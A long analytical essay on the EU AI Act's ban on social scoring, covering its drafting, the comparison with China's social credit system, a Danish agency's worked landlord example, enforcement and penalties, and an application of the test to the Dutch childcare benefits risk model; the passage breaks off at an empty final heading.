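# The EU AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring and Its Basis in Human Dignity

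## The text of the ban and the comparison with China

Social scoring means evaluating or classifying people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The resulting social score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The European Union (EU) bans only some social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c) of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a regulation it adopted in June 2024. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (March 2026) found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under the ban. Anyone judging whether a scoring system is banned therefore has to rely mainly on the legal text and the European Commission's interpretation of it.

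Under the AI Act, the rules get stricter as the risk rises. The Act imposes no duties on most AI systems and only transparency duties on some. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan, are lawful but subject to duties such as data governance and human oversight. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. The original eight include social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the prediction of crime from a person's profile alone. A later amending law, the AI Omnibus, adds a ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview dates this addition to December 2026.

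The bans apply to providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and to deployers, who use it. A market surveillance authority in each member state checks compliance and can impose penalties.

Recital 31 of the Act explains the purpose of the ban on social scoring. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles and are not themselves rules. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the Commission's interpretation of each ban, with many examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

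### What Article 5(1)(c) forbids

The article covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it, so the seller of a scoring tool can break the rule as well as the agency that runs it. The ban applies only to systems used "for the evaluation or classification of natural persons or groups of persons", where natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies. The evaluation or classification must also take place "over a certain period of time", which suggests that a single grade given on one occasion would not count.

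The score is based on either people's social behaviour or their personal or personality characteristics, which may be "known, inferred or predicted". A system can therefore fall under the article without observing anyone's conduct, for example by estimating how reliable people are from their address and family situation.

The social score must then lead to what the article calls "detrimental or unfavourable" treatment. Treatment is detrimental if it causes the person some harm or disadvantage. It is unfavourable if the person fares worse than others, for instance because an inspector picks their file, even without proof of harm.

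Bad treatment breaks the rule only if it meets at least one of two conditions. The first, in point (i), is that the treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. It would clearly apply to a landlord who turns away a tenant because of a score based on the tenant's behaviour in online games. The second, in point (ii), is that the treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity". This can apply even if the data and the treatment belong to the same context. For example, a city library could break the rule by letting an AI system bar readers for life after a few late returns.

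In the European Commission's online text, *Recital 31* gives human dignity, the worth every person has as a person, as one of the reasons for the ban. The recital also exempts lawful evaluation of people for a specific purpose, and the ban's practical reach depends largely on this exemption.

### From the expert group to the final text

In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group's recommendations of June 2019 included a ban on AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals. ALLAI, whose founders had contributed to the document, in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* put this first among the fifteen most eye-catching proposals. The group called for the ban despite internal disagreement. Members described pressure from industry that led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable", as Veale and Zuiderveen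 Borgesius (2021) recount in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the policy analyst Fanny Hidvegi, publicly condemned the June report, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019).

When the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it turned that call into a narrower legal rule. The proposed ban covered only scoring of people's "trustworthiness" by public authorities or on their behalf. The draft recital, which the MEPs Melchior and Toom (2024) reprinted beside their own amendment, referred to scoring "for general purpose" by those same authorities and already mentioned the right to dignity. The proposal also included the two conditions on treatment.

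Two months later the EU's data protection authorities objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They feared that the criteria in Article 5 limited the bans so much that the bans could be meaningless in practice. They objected that the ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities, because social media and cloud companies also hold vast amounts of personal data and can score people with it. They also criticized the phrase "over a certain period of time" and the vague wording of the two conditions. They wanted the law to prohibit any type of social scoring.

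The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the same draft from the perspective of people who might have to apply it. They noted that the Commission had not defined "trustworthiness". The word ordinarily covers competence as well as good faith, so a great many scores would count as measures of trustworthiness.

They expected the idea of an unrelated context to cause more trouble. If an authority reads "context" narrowly, a welfare office may score people only on their dealings with public bodies. A broader reading would also let the office use credit card records, because those records and welfare payments both involve flows of money. The draft gave no way to choose between these readings, although the choice determines whether a large share of welfare scoring is legal.

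The two scholars also worried about responsibility. The ban applies when a score "leads to" bad treatment. A vendor can blame its customers for how they used the score, and the customers can reply that it was only one factor in a human decision, so both may escape the ban. The scholars saw no clear reason to spare private companies, since firms control delivery, telecommunications and transport, and exclusion from these can hurt a person as badly as exclusion from a public service. They thought legislators still had work to do to make the provision "clearly applicable to anything".

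In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended the ban to private actors, as eucrim reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament's negotiators included the same extension in their compromise text in February 2023, according to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its amendments to the whole bill by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Both institutions supported the extension, and the final text of 2024 covers social scoring by public and private actors.

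The final text also dropped the word "trustworthiness", so a provider cannot defend a system by arguing that its score measures something other than trustworthiness, such as the risk of fraud or a family's need for help. The text kept the two conditions and the time requirement, although the data protection authorities had wanted the time requirement removed. It also left open when a score "leads to" a decision, a question the Commission later addressed in its guidelines.

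### The ban as an answer to China

Journalists tied the ban to China from the beginning. In June 2019, Engadget used the name of the Chinese programme in its headline, *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems*, and Boing Boing wrote of "Chinese-style Citizen Scores". An article on the Joint Opinion, reposted as DP Tribune's *ban biometric surveillance in public to safeguard rights*, described EU lawmakers as keen to keep a China-style social credit system out of the region. Bertuzzi described social scoring as a "pervasive population control system" used in parts of China.

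Recital 31 does not name a country. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives several examples of banned practices, including a government that rates its citizens on their social interactions, online activities, purchases and punctuality in paying bills. People with low scores then have trouble travelling, renting a flat, borrowing money and finding work. This example does not name a country either, but most readers will think of China.

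### What China's social credit system is

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the country's social credit system in June 2014 with a *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014–2020)*. The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, covers honesty and the keeping of promises as well as the ability to repay a loan, and the planners wanted to strengthen all of these in government, commerce, social life and the courts. The problems they listed included food and drug scandals, commercial fraud, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic misconduct. They proposed shared records, rewards for people and firms with good records, and punishments for those with bad ones, but they did not propose giving each citizen a numerical score.

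Courts impose the best-known punishment. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published a list of people and companies that fail to obey a judgment, typically debtors who can pay but do not. Related court rules bar these debtors from flying, taking high-speed trains, staying in luxury hotels and sending their children to expensive private schools. By the end of 2018 Chinese authorities had counted about 17.5 million blocked purchases of air tickets and 5.5 million of high-speed rail tickets. The list has not been limited to evasive businessmen. The investigative journalist Liu Hu discovered while trying to book a flight that a court had put him on it after a defamation case.

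Some Chinese cities score their residents with points, or used to. Rongcheng, on the coast of Shandong province, ran the most famous scheme, which Simina Mistreanu described in *Foreign Policy* in 2018. Each resident started with 1,000 points. A traffic ticket took away five, and a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act, added 30. The total determined a grade, with D at the bottom. Residents with top grades could hire public bicycles without a deposit, got a discount on winter heating and had better terms at the bank. The schemes differed from city to city, and a score from one did not count in another. In 2019 a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency in charge of social credit, announced that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them.

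Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often mistook for the government's system, is a commercial product. Ant Financial, the payments affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched it in January 2015. It gave people who signed up a score between 350 and 950, based on their payment history, purchases, personal details and contacts. A high score let them rent things without a deposit. The product had some link to the state, since Ant lowered the scores of people on the court's debtor list. But China's central bank never gave Sesame Credit its own licence as a personal credit bureau.

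Most of the system concerns companies and is in substance business regulation, though heavily publicised. Every registered firm has an 18-digit "unified social credit code", under which regulators file its licences, violations and penalties. The tax authorities also grade firms from A to D.

The more recent rules mostly restrain local officials. The planning agency and the central bank now publish national lists of the data that count as credit information and of the punishments that agencies may impose for a bad record. They released the second edition of both lists at the end of 2022. The government published a draft law on social credit in November 2022. In March 2025, the offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued 23 further measures, including some that make it easier for people and firms to clear their records.

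The claim that every Chinese citizen has one national score is false, as specialists have pointed out for years. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, argued in 2017 that foreign reporting had confused the government's plan with Sesame Credit. Vincent Brussee, a researcher who has studied the official documents, called the system "actually quite boring" in the title of a 2021 article in *Foreign Policy*. That may go a little too far, because people on the debtor list lose real freedoms and the state that keeps the records also jails its critics.

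### Which Chinese practices the ban would catch

The AI Act does not apply to what Chinese authorities do in China, so the question is how its ban would apply to these practices if someone used them in Europe.

China's court blacklist would not meet the first element of Article 5(1)(c), because a court adds debtors after they breach a judgment and no AI system evaluates them. Banning someone from flying over an unpaid debt might well count as treatment in an unrelated context, and some would call it disproportionate, but the article does not apply when people using ordinary databases make and enforce the decision. Any restriction would have to come from other EU law, such as data protection law.

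Rongcheng's scheme comes closer to what the Act bans. The city evaluated residents over time, by their social behaviour in many areas of life, and treated them better or worse as a result. The European Commission gives a very similar example of a banned practice, in which a municipality scores residents' trustworthiness on things like overdue library books, rubbish put out on the wrong day and too little volunteering, and withdraws benefits from those who score badly. But this imaginary municipality uses an AI system, while a scheme like Rongcheng's can run on clerks and a fixed table of points. The Council narrowed the definition of AI in 2022 to separate it from simpler software, as eucrim notes, so a spreadsheet that adds and subtracts points would probably fall outside the ban. If the city used an AI model to infer residents' conduct from camera footage, the ban could apply to the same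 scheme.

Of the Chinese practices, Sesame Credit fits the wording of the final ban best, provided that its software counts as an AI system. It rates individuals over time based on their behaviour and characteristics, and people with low scores pay deposits that others do not, which is unfavourable treatment even if nobody is harmed. Whether it would be illegal depends on the data behind each decision. A person's record of returning rented bicycles is relevant to a bicycle deposit, but their friends' habits are hard to connect with it. The ban in the Commission's 2021 draft would have applied only if a public authority was involved.

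Company ratings, the largest part of the Chinese system, would mostly stay legal because the article protects only human beings. The European Commission considers the ban applicable, however, where a company's score combines evaluations of its individual employees and directly affects those employees.

### Whether the comparison helped

The Chinese example probably made the ban easy to explain and awkward to oppose, though the evidence here does not prove that it won votes. A person turned away at a railway station is easier to picture than "treatment in an unrelated social context". The proposal to ban social scoring lasted from 2019 to 2024 and expanded along the way, while other ideas fared worse. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recall that a leaked draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the final version lacked. Critics could also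 use the Chinese example against the Commission, as in the article that DP Tribune reposted, which argued that by leaving private biometric surveillance legal, the EU risked letting a system like China's develop on its own territory.

The case against the comparison with China begins with the 2021 draft, which proposed a ban that closely matched the popular image of China as a state that gives its citizens a general score for trustworthiness. The drafters may plausibly have had this image in mind and overlooked companies because of it. The legislators corrected the text, but the image persists and is a poor guide for anyone applying the law. An official who compares the office's fraud-detection software with a Chinese citizen score will see no resemblance and may not check further whether the ban applies.

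Most of the European Commission's examples involve offices of this kind. A tax authority selects returns for inspection partly by taxpayers' social habits, a welfare agency looks for fraud among people whose spouse has a certain nationality, and an employment agency scores job seekers on their marital status and chronic illnesses. Poland had a system similar to the employment agency's and dropped it after it was ruled unconstitutional. Another example closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

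## How to decide whether a scoring system is banned

Section 4 of the European Commission's guidelines groups the elements of Article 5(1)(c) into three conditions: an AI system on the market or in use, an evaluation or classification of people over time, and a social score that leads to one of the two forbidden kinds of treatment. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse* (2025), a guide to the ban from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), lists five conditions because it counts the time requirement and the basis of the score separately. Under both versions, the ban applies only if every condition is met.

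The Danish guide works through an invented case. A large private letting company uses an AI system to gather data on tenants and applicants over a long period. The data come from social media and other public sources, data brokers, and the housing estates themselves, including data on who comes and goes late in the evening. The system gives each person a "social behaviour score" from 1 to 100 and keeps updating it. Its indicators include time spent in high-crime areas, many Facebook posts about parties, and ties to people with low scores. Applicants with low scores are rejected automatically. The company watches low-scoring tenants more closely, keeps them out of the party room and limits when they can use the shared laundry. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen concludes that the ban applies, then changes the facts to test when it would no longer apply.

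### An AI system that scores people

The landlord meets the first condition by using the system in Denmark. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act does not cover research before a system's release or systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but neither exclusion applies to letting flats.

Giving people marks from 1 to 100 also counts as "evaluation or classification". Classification is the broader term because it includes sorting people by age, sex or height without judging them.

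According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the ban would not apply if the landlord's system only collected information and an employee later read it and formed an opinion, because the system would no longer evaluate or classify anyone. The landlord would still hold the same intrusive file on every tenant. This loophole is probably narrower than it looks, since a ranking or a label also counts as a score. Software that flagged certain files for attention, or put the most worrying applicants at the top of a list, could easily bring the landlord back under the ban.

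### One assessment or several

If the landlord instead assessed applicants only once, when they applied for a flat, and did not update the information or monitor them afterwards, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen would consider the system outside the ban because it would not meet the time requirement.

The European Commission looks at whether the data span a period of time. It would exclude from the ban a one-off rating based on data "from a very specific individual context", but it warns against using this requirement to get around the ban. In its example, a migration authority watches refugee camps with cameras and motion sensors to estimate which migrants might abscond. This meets the requirement because the data cover a period. A landlord who checks an applicant once, but feeds the system three years of Facebook posts, would also meet it.

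The Danish guide is not quite consistent on this point. In its general explanation, the agency also considers whether an evaluation rests on more than a snapshot of data from one context, and it contrasts a lengthy adoption case with a job interview. The number of assessments seems to be decisive only in the landlord example.

The Commission's reading is more convincing. People usually apply for a flat, a loan or a job once, so a ban that ignored single assessments would miss many of the decisions that harm people most. Some of the Commission's own examples of banned scoring, such as an employment agency that scores job seekers after an interview, also look like single assessments. Still, neither text is binding, and a Danish landlord would have to deal with the Danish agency first. A landlord elsewhere in the EU would be unwise to rely on the exception.

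### Behaviour and characteristics

A scoring system can be banned only if it assesses people based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen expects most AI systems that assess people to meet this condition. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, health and the type of car someone drives.

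The article's distinction between known, inferred and predicted characteristics matters more later in the test. A known characteristic is one that someone has entered into the system, and it can usually be checked. An inferred one is derived from other information, while a predicted one is estimated from patterns and may be wrong. The European Commission considers these differences relevant to whether scoring is accurate and fair, especially when the data is hard to verify. The landlord's tenants could correct a wrong address, but they would struggle to disprove a data broker's guess about their lifestyle.

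### When a score leads to treatment

The landlord's software rejects low-scoring applicants automatically, so the score clearly causes the rejection. The link is harder to judge if a letting agent sees the score and then decides. The European Commission requires the score to play "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision, but it need not be the only cause. It is enough that the system is intended to produce the bad treatment or capable of producing it, even if nobody has suffered it yet. This matters for a company that sells scoring software before any customer has used it.

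The landlord would not avoid the ban by buying scores from someone else. For this point, the Commission relies on the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by grouping them with others who share their characteristics, and supplies the result to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, if the bank draws strongly on the score.

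Applied to the AI Act, this reasoning partly answers the worry of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius that vendors and customers could each blame the other. But the Court was interpreting a different law, and the Commission gives no measure of what "sufficiently important" means. In the case before the Court, the bank refused almost all applicants whose score was too low. A landlord could check for the same pattern by counting how often letting agents overrule the system. If they do so once in two hundred applications, the human decision is mostly a formality.

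### Unrelated data and excessive consequences

The landlord's system meets both conditions on treatment. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen finds that it meets the unrelated-context condition because the data came from settings quite different from letting flats and using shared rooms.

To decide whether a context is unrelated, the European Commission asks whether the data lack an apparent connection with the purpose of the evaluation, or whether their use leads to general surveillance. It notes that such uses mostly go against what people reasonably expect. This shifts the question from where the data came from to whether they are relevant, which helps scorers in one way, because they may use data from elsewhere that bear on the purpose. But a statistical correlation does not seem to be enough. The Commission's examples of banned scoring include a welfare agency that treats having an internet connection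 as a sign of fraud, even though the agency may well do so because its model found a pattern.

To judge whether treatment is disproportionate, the Commission compares how severely it affects a person's rights with how serious the behaviour was. It also considers fairness and social justice. In one of its examples, a public agency profiles families to find children at risk and takes children away even over minor failings, such as a few missed doctor's appointments or traffic fines. Treatment can also be unjustified because it has no legitimate aim. In the landlord case, living in a certain postcode is not misbehaviour, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen considers it both unjustified and disproportionate to deny people housing on that basis.

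In the last variation, the system decides only who may borrow the party room. It uses only the tenant's own record of noise complaints, damaged furnishings and cleaners' reports to estimate how likely the tenant is to leave the room in an unacceptable state. This is still social scoring and still leads to unfavourable treatment, but Digitaliseringsstyrelsen considers it lawful under the article because the data are closely connected with the decision and the consequence is proportionate.

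That variation changes both the data and the consequence, so it helps to consider each change separately. If the landlord used the same noise complaints to evict a tenant after two loud parties, the data would still be relevant, but the disproportion condition could well apply. If the landlord refused the party room because of a tenant's low income, the consequence would be minor, but the unrelated-context condition might be met.

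A scoring system that rewards people instead of punishing them may still be banned. The European Commission points out that preferential treatment for some people means less favourable treatment for the rest, for example when an authority decides who gets priority for housing.

### Scoring that stays lawful

The European Commission cites the exemption in Recital 31 to reassure many industries that their scoring can be legal. For example, a lender may score customers by their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant information of this kind and forbids them to use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records. But a private credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide on a housing loan violates the ban.

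Under a telematics tariff, an insurer uses a device in the car to record how a customer drives, and may raise the premium of someone who speeds, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk. However, the Commission objects to a life insurer that obtains spending data from a bank and uses it to refuse applicants or charge them more, because it considers that data unrelated to eligibility for life insurance.

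Companies may check transactions and a customer's history for financial fraud, and a welfare agency may check for fraud using lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit. An online shop may offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods if everyone else can still use the standard process.

User ratings of a driver or a holiday host fall outside the ban because they add up individual customers' opinions, which doesn't require AI. If a platform combined the ratings with other information and used an AI system to evaluate the driver as a person, the whole test would apply.

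Police have the most freedom to score people. They may use social behaviour from several contexts if the data are relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime and the treatment is proportionate under criminal and police law. A separate ban also stops them from predicting crime solely from someone's profile.

None of these activities is automatically exempt, because in each case the Commission adds that the data must be relevant, the treatment proportionate, or both. Someone who relies on Recital 31 therefore has to show much the same things as someone who argues that the two conditions are not met.

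### Who decides what is relevant

All this depends on words such as "relevant" and "related", which the European Commission leaves to case-by-case assessment. A fair objection is that its examples often assume the answer. In one example, adapted by Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, a tax authority picks out people who often buy expensive designer handbags or go on holiday. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen calls this information irrelevant to the tax case, but frequent purchases of designer handbags seem quite relevant if someone declares a very low income. The same argument applies to the landlord's indicators, since many Facebook posts about parties may help predict the future state of the party room.

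The Commission's examples from refugee camps are also hard to reconcile. It suggests that the ban may apply to a system that monitors residents to predict who will abscond. Yet it accepts using data on whether residents follow camp rules to make decisions about resettlement or employment, because it considers those data relevant. It does not explain why following camp rules bears on someone's suitability for a job.

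The European Parliament made a similar complaint to the Commission in a question about the system used by Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark. Parliament called the definition of social scoring unclear and asked under what conditions the ban would cover the agency's system. An official who runs such a system needs to know those conditions, but the guidelines give only examples to compare it with.

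The Commission treats scoring as less likely to be banned when a law specifies which data are relevant to the evaluation, so a government might try to legalise its own scoring by passing a law that lists whatever data it wants to use. The Commission says national law must itself comply with EU law, and a court can set aside a national rule that conflicts with data protection law, non-discrimination law or the Charter of Fundamental Rights. But until someone brings a case, officials will normally apply the national law as it stands.

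Some sectors therefore have more certainty than others. A bank can check its data against the Consumer Credit Directive, but landlords and welfare offices have no comparable EU list. Their safest course is to drop any variable if they could not explain to the person concerned how it relates to the decision.

### Proof and penalties

If a market surveillance authority investigates, the European Commission expects the provider and the deployer, each within their own responsibilities, to show that the practice is legitimate. They have to explain how the system works and where its data come from, and show that they collected the data lawfully, that the data relate to the context in which they use the score, that the system performs as intended, and that any bad treatment is justified and proportionate. The landlord would need a reason for every indicator, and it is hard to think of one for holding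 a tenant's low-scoring friends against them. But Article 5 contains no rule on proof, so a company that challenged a fine in court could argue that the authority has to prove the breach.

Under Article 99 of the Act, the fine for breaking the ban can reach 35 million euros or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds 500 million euros. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, which matters because examples of banned scoring often involve tax and welfare offices.

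The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules on enforcing the bans did not apply until 2 August 2026, and member states were still designating their authorities in May of that year. They told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge how effective the bans were.

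Denmark moved earlier than most, and its government introduced a bill on authorities and sanctions for banned practices in February 2025 (Chambers and Partners, *Artificial Intelligence 2025*, 2025). Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* lists the bans that the agency supervises, including the bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work. In September 2026 the agency announced that it had completed its first inspections (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). They included the telemarketing industry, where software that reads the emotions of call-centre staff seems a more likely concern than social scoring. As of early December 2026, no authority in the EU appears to have announced a fine or an order under the social scoring ban.

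When cases do come, countries may treat them differently. For example, one country could adopt the first reading of the landlord's single assessment and another the second. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports researchers' concern that the Act's largely decentralised enforcement could be uneven. Under the GDPR, by contrast, national authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases.

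### What the delay of the high-risk duties means

The AI Omnibus of 2026 did not change the wording of the social scoring ban. It added a ban on sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). More important for scoring, it delayed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as lending, recruitment and public benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

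Until then, the AI Act imposes hardly any duties on the use of a credit score or a welfare fraud score that falls outside the ban. The deployer must still obey data protection law, non-discrimination law and any rules for the sector, but the Act does not yet require data governance, human oversight or an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The delay also affects the ban itself, because the European Commission suggests that meeting the high-risk requirements can help keep a system from becoming banned social scoring, and those requirements remain optional for providers and deployers for another year. Meanwhile, a market surveillance authority faced with a borderline system has little choice between treating it as banned and leaving most of the work to other regulators.

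Some scoring will still fall outside both the ban and the high-risk duties after December 2027. The list of high-risk uses covers creditworthiness and public benefits but not tenant screening by private landlords. If the Danish reading of the time requirement is right, a landlord could assess each applicant once, using years of social media posts, without breaking the ban or taking on the high-risk duties. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, above all the GDPR.

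## Applying the test to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The European Commission's examples of banned scoring include a tax authority that profiles recipients of child benefit, with a footnote citing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed. For part of that period, it used a risk model to choose whose applications to check. The AI Act came later and does not apply retroactively, but this well-documented case shows how the test works on real facts.

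### How parents lost their benefit

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance. About 583,000 households received this benefit, according to the 2020 investigation report of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. Toeslagen ("benefits"), a department of the tax authority, pays out, checks and reclaims the benefit.

Parents had to prove that they had paid the full cost of care, including their own share. If they could not, Toeslagen reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. For example, parents with care costs of €12,000 and a benefit of €10,000 owed €2,000 themselves. If they paid only €1,500, a proportionate reduction would have cost them about €417, but the all-or-nothing rule required them to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld this practice for years. In October 2019 it reversed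 its position and held that the law left room for a proportionate reduction.

Many families came under suspicion as a group. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find intermediaries, often childminding agencies, that helped parents cheat. When the team suspected an agency, Toeslagen could stop its customers' benefits before establishing what each customer had done. The National Ombudsman examined one of these investigations in 2017 and found that Toeslagen had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. From 2013, when the team requested data on parents, it asked for their first and second nationalities.

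Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a payment plan based on their income. Toeslagen refused if it attributed the debt to "intent or gross negligence", a label it often applied based on little more than the size of the debt.

In 2012, Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, was told to repay the childcare benefits she had received since 2008. Politico reported in 2022 that the demand was for more than €100,000. Repaying €100,000 over the usual 24 months would take almost €4,200 a month.

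*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Roughly 70,000 people applied for compensation, and the authorities have recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and their children get between €2,000 and €10,000 each. At the start of 2026, many parents were still waiting for a decision on their further losses.

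### What the risk model did

Toeslagen ran its risk classification model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, just before it paid out rent and childcare benefits. The model assessed new applications and changes to existing ones. According to an official report to the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of parliament, the model learned from earlier applications that staff had found to be correct or incorrect, and the weights of its indicators changed from one run to the next. It gave each application a risk score, and the applications with the highest scores went to staff to check by hand.

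An annex to the government's letters to parliament, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, lists the indicators that the risk classification model used for childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019. The number of people registered at the applicant's address appears in all six years, and the applicant's outstanding debts appear in five. Others were the distance between home and childcare, how often the applicant had moved house, and changes in the method of payment.

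The model also used nationality. According to a November 2021 letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer), the AP concluded in July 2020 that this was discriminatory and therefore improper, and that it was unnecessary because Toeslagen could have used less intrusive means. A later government analysis found that the model selected people with low incomes, single people and people with another nationality relatively often.

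When the model selected an application, Toeslagen delayed payment until an employee had dealt with the application. In July 2020 Toeslagen permanently shut the model down because it did not comply with the GDPR, as the state secretary told the Tweede Kamer (2023). Toeslagen's managers approved the data protection impact assessment, a study of the model's risks to people's privacy and other rights, in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

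The AP started investigating after a tip in April 2017 about dual nationality. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The IT news site Computable reported that the tax authority should have erased data on Dutch citizens' second nationality in January 2014, since a second nationality has no bearing on the right to childcare benefit.

### Two other systems: FSV and SyRI

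Accounts of the scandal often confuse the risk model with two other systems. One was the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), the tax authority's register of suspected fraud. Staff entered signals from internal systems, other public bodies and third parties, and could look people up in it. It held data on more than 270,000 people when the tax authority took it offline in February 2020. As the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, the AP found that the register had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. The AP fined the tax authority €3.7 million for it in April 2022. A register like this can ruin someone's dealings with the state, but, like China's court blacklist, it falls outside Article 5(1)(c) if it doesn't use an AI system.

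Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) belonged to the Ministry of Social Affairs and was not part of the administration of childcare benefit. It combined data from many public bodies, including data on debts, household composition and water and electricity use, to find possible fraud in selected neighbourhoods. The authorities used it five times between 2015 and 2019. On 5 February 2020, the district court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for violating the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so it is hard to tell whether SyRI would have counted as AI.

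### The risk model under Article 5(1)(c)

The benefits model would very probably count as an AI system because it derived its weights from data. Toeslagen would be the deployer, and also the provider if it had developed the model itself.

Toeslagen could make only a weak argument that the model looked for errors in applications and did not evaluate people. Someone's debts, house moves and nationality are facts about the person, and the European Commission treats a similar tool that selects tax returns as social scoring. The time requirement should also be met, since the number of times someone has moved or changed their method of payment covers a period of time. Only the Danish agency's stricter reading leaves some doubt, for a parent whom the model scored only once.

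The score also led to unfavourable treatment, since Toeslagen singled people out for checks and withheld their payments while it carried them out. The delay may have harmed a parent who owed a nursery several hundred euros that month, in which case the treatment was also detrimental.

The state secretary told the Tweede Kamer in December 2021 that a high score did not always lead to a check. Staff did not receive applications in which nothing had changed, those already under objection, or those that Toeslagen had recently checked. A high score did not harm parents in these groups that month. But for the parents whom the model selected, the score was clearly important enough to count as a cause of the check and the delay.

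Whether the unrelated-context condition is met depends on the indicator. The distance to the nursery seems relevant, since parents who claim for care 150 kilometres from home may not be using it. Data on changes in the method of payment came from the benefits system itself. House moves are harder to connect with errors in a childcare claim, although a move can change who belongs to the household. Nationality is the clearest problem. It has some connection with entitlement, because foreign parents must be lawfully resident, but the AP's finding that Toeslagen did not need it would make its use hard to defend.

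Nationality also matters for the disproportion condition. Being foreign is not misconduct, so it cannot justify a delay in payment. If Toeslagen had removed nationality from the model and checked files within a few days, the condition would have been much harder to meet. The model would then have resembled the fraud checks that the Commission accepts, although Toeslagen would still have had to defend the remaining indicators.

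So the ban would probably have applied to the model as Toeslagen actually used it, but perhaps not to a slightly different version.

### How the Commission's example differs from the case

In the Commission's example, an AI system assigns parents suspected of fraud to categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence", using criteria like low income and dual nationality. The authority inspects their files, often stops their benefit, demands repayment and denies them standard debt repayment arrangements.

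In the Netherlands, officials assigned those labels. The model produced a risk score and did not determine anyone's right to benefits. The question of intent arose later, during debt collection. Dual nationality also played a different role than in the example. Staff could see it in the benefits system, but the AP did not establish that they used it to select people. The unlawful indicator in the risk model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

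The footnote adds to the confusion because neither source it cites is about the risk model. One is the Ombudsman's report on 232 families, whose troubles began with the investigation of a childminding agency, and the other is the judgment on SyRI.

A system that worked as the Commission's example describes would deserve a ban. But the example could mislead officials in the same way as the comparison with China, because software that only ranks files may look harmless next to software that labels people as fraudsters.

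### How much harm came from the score

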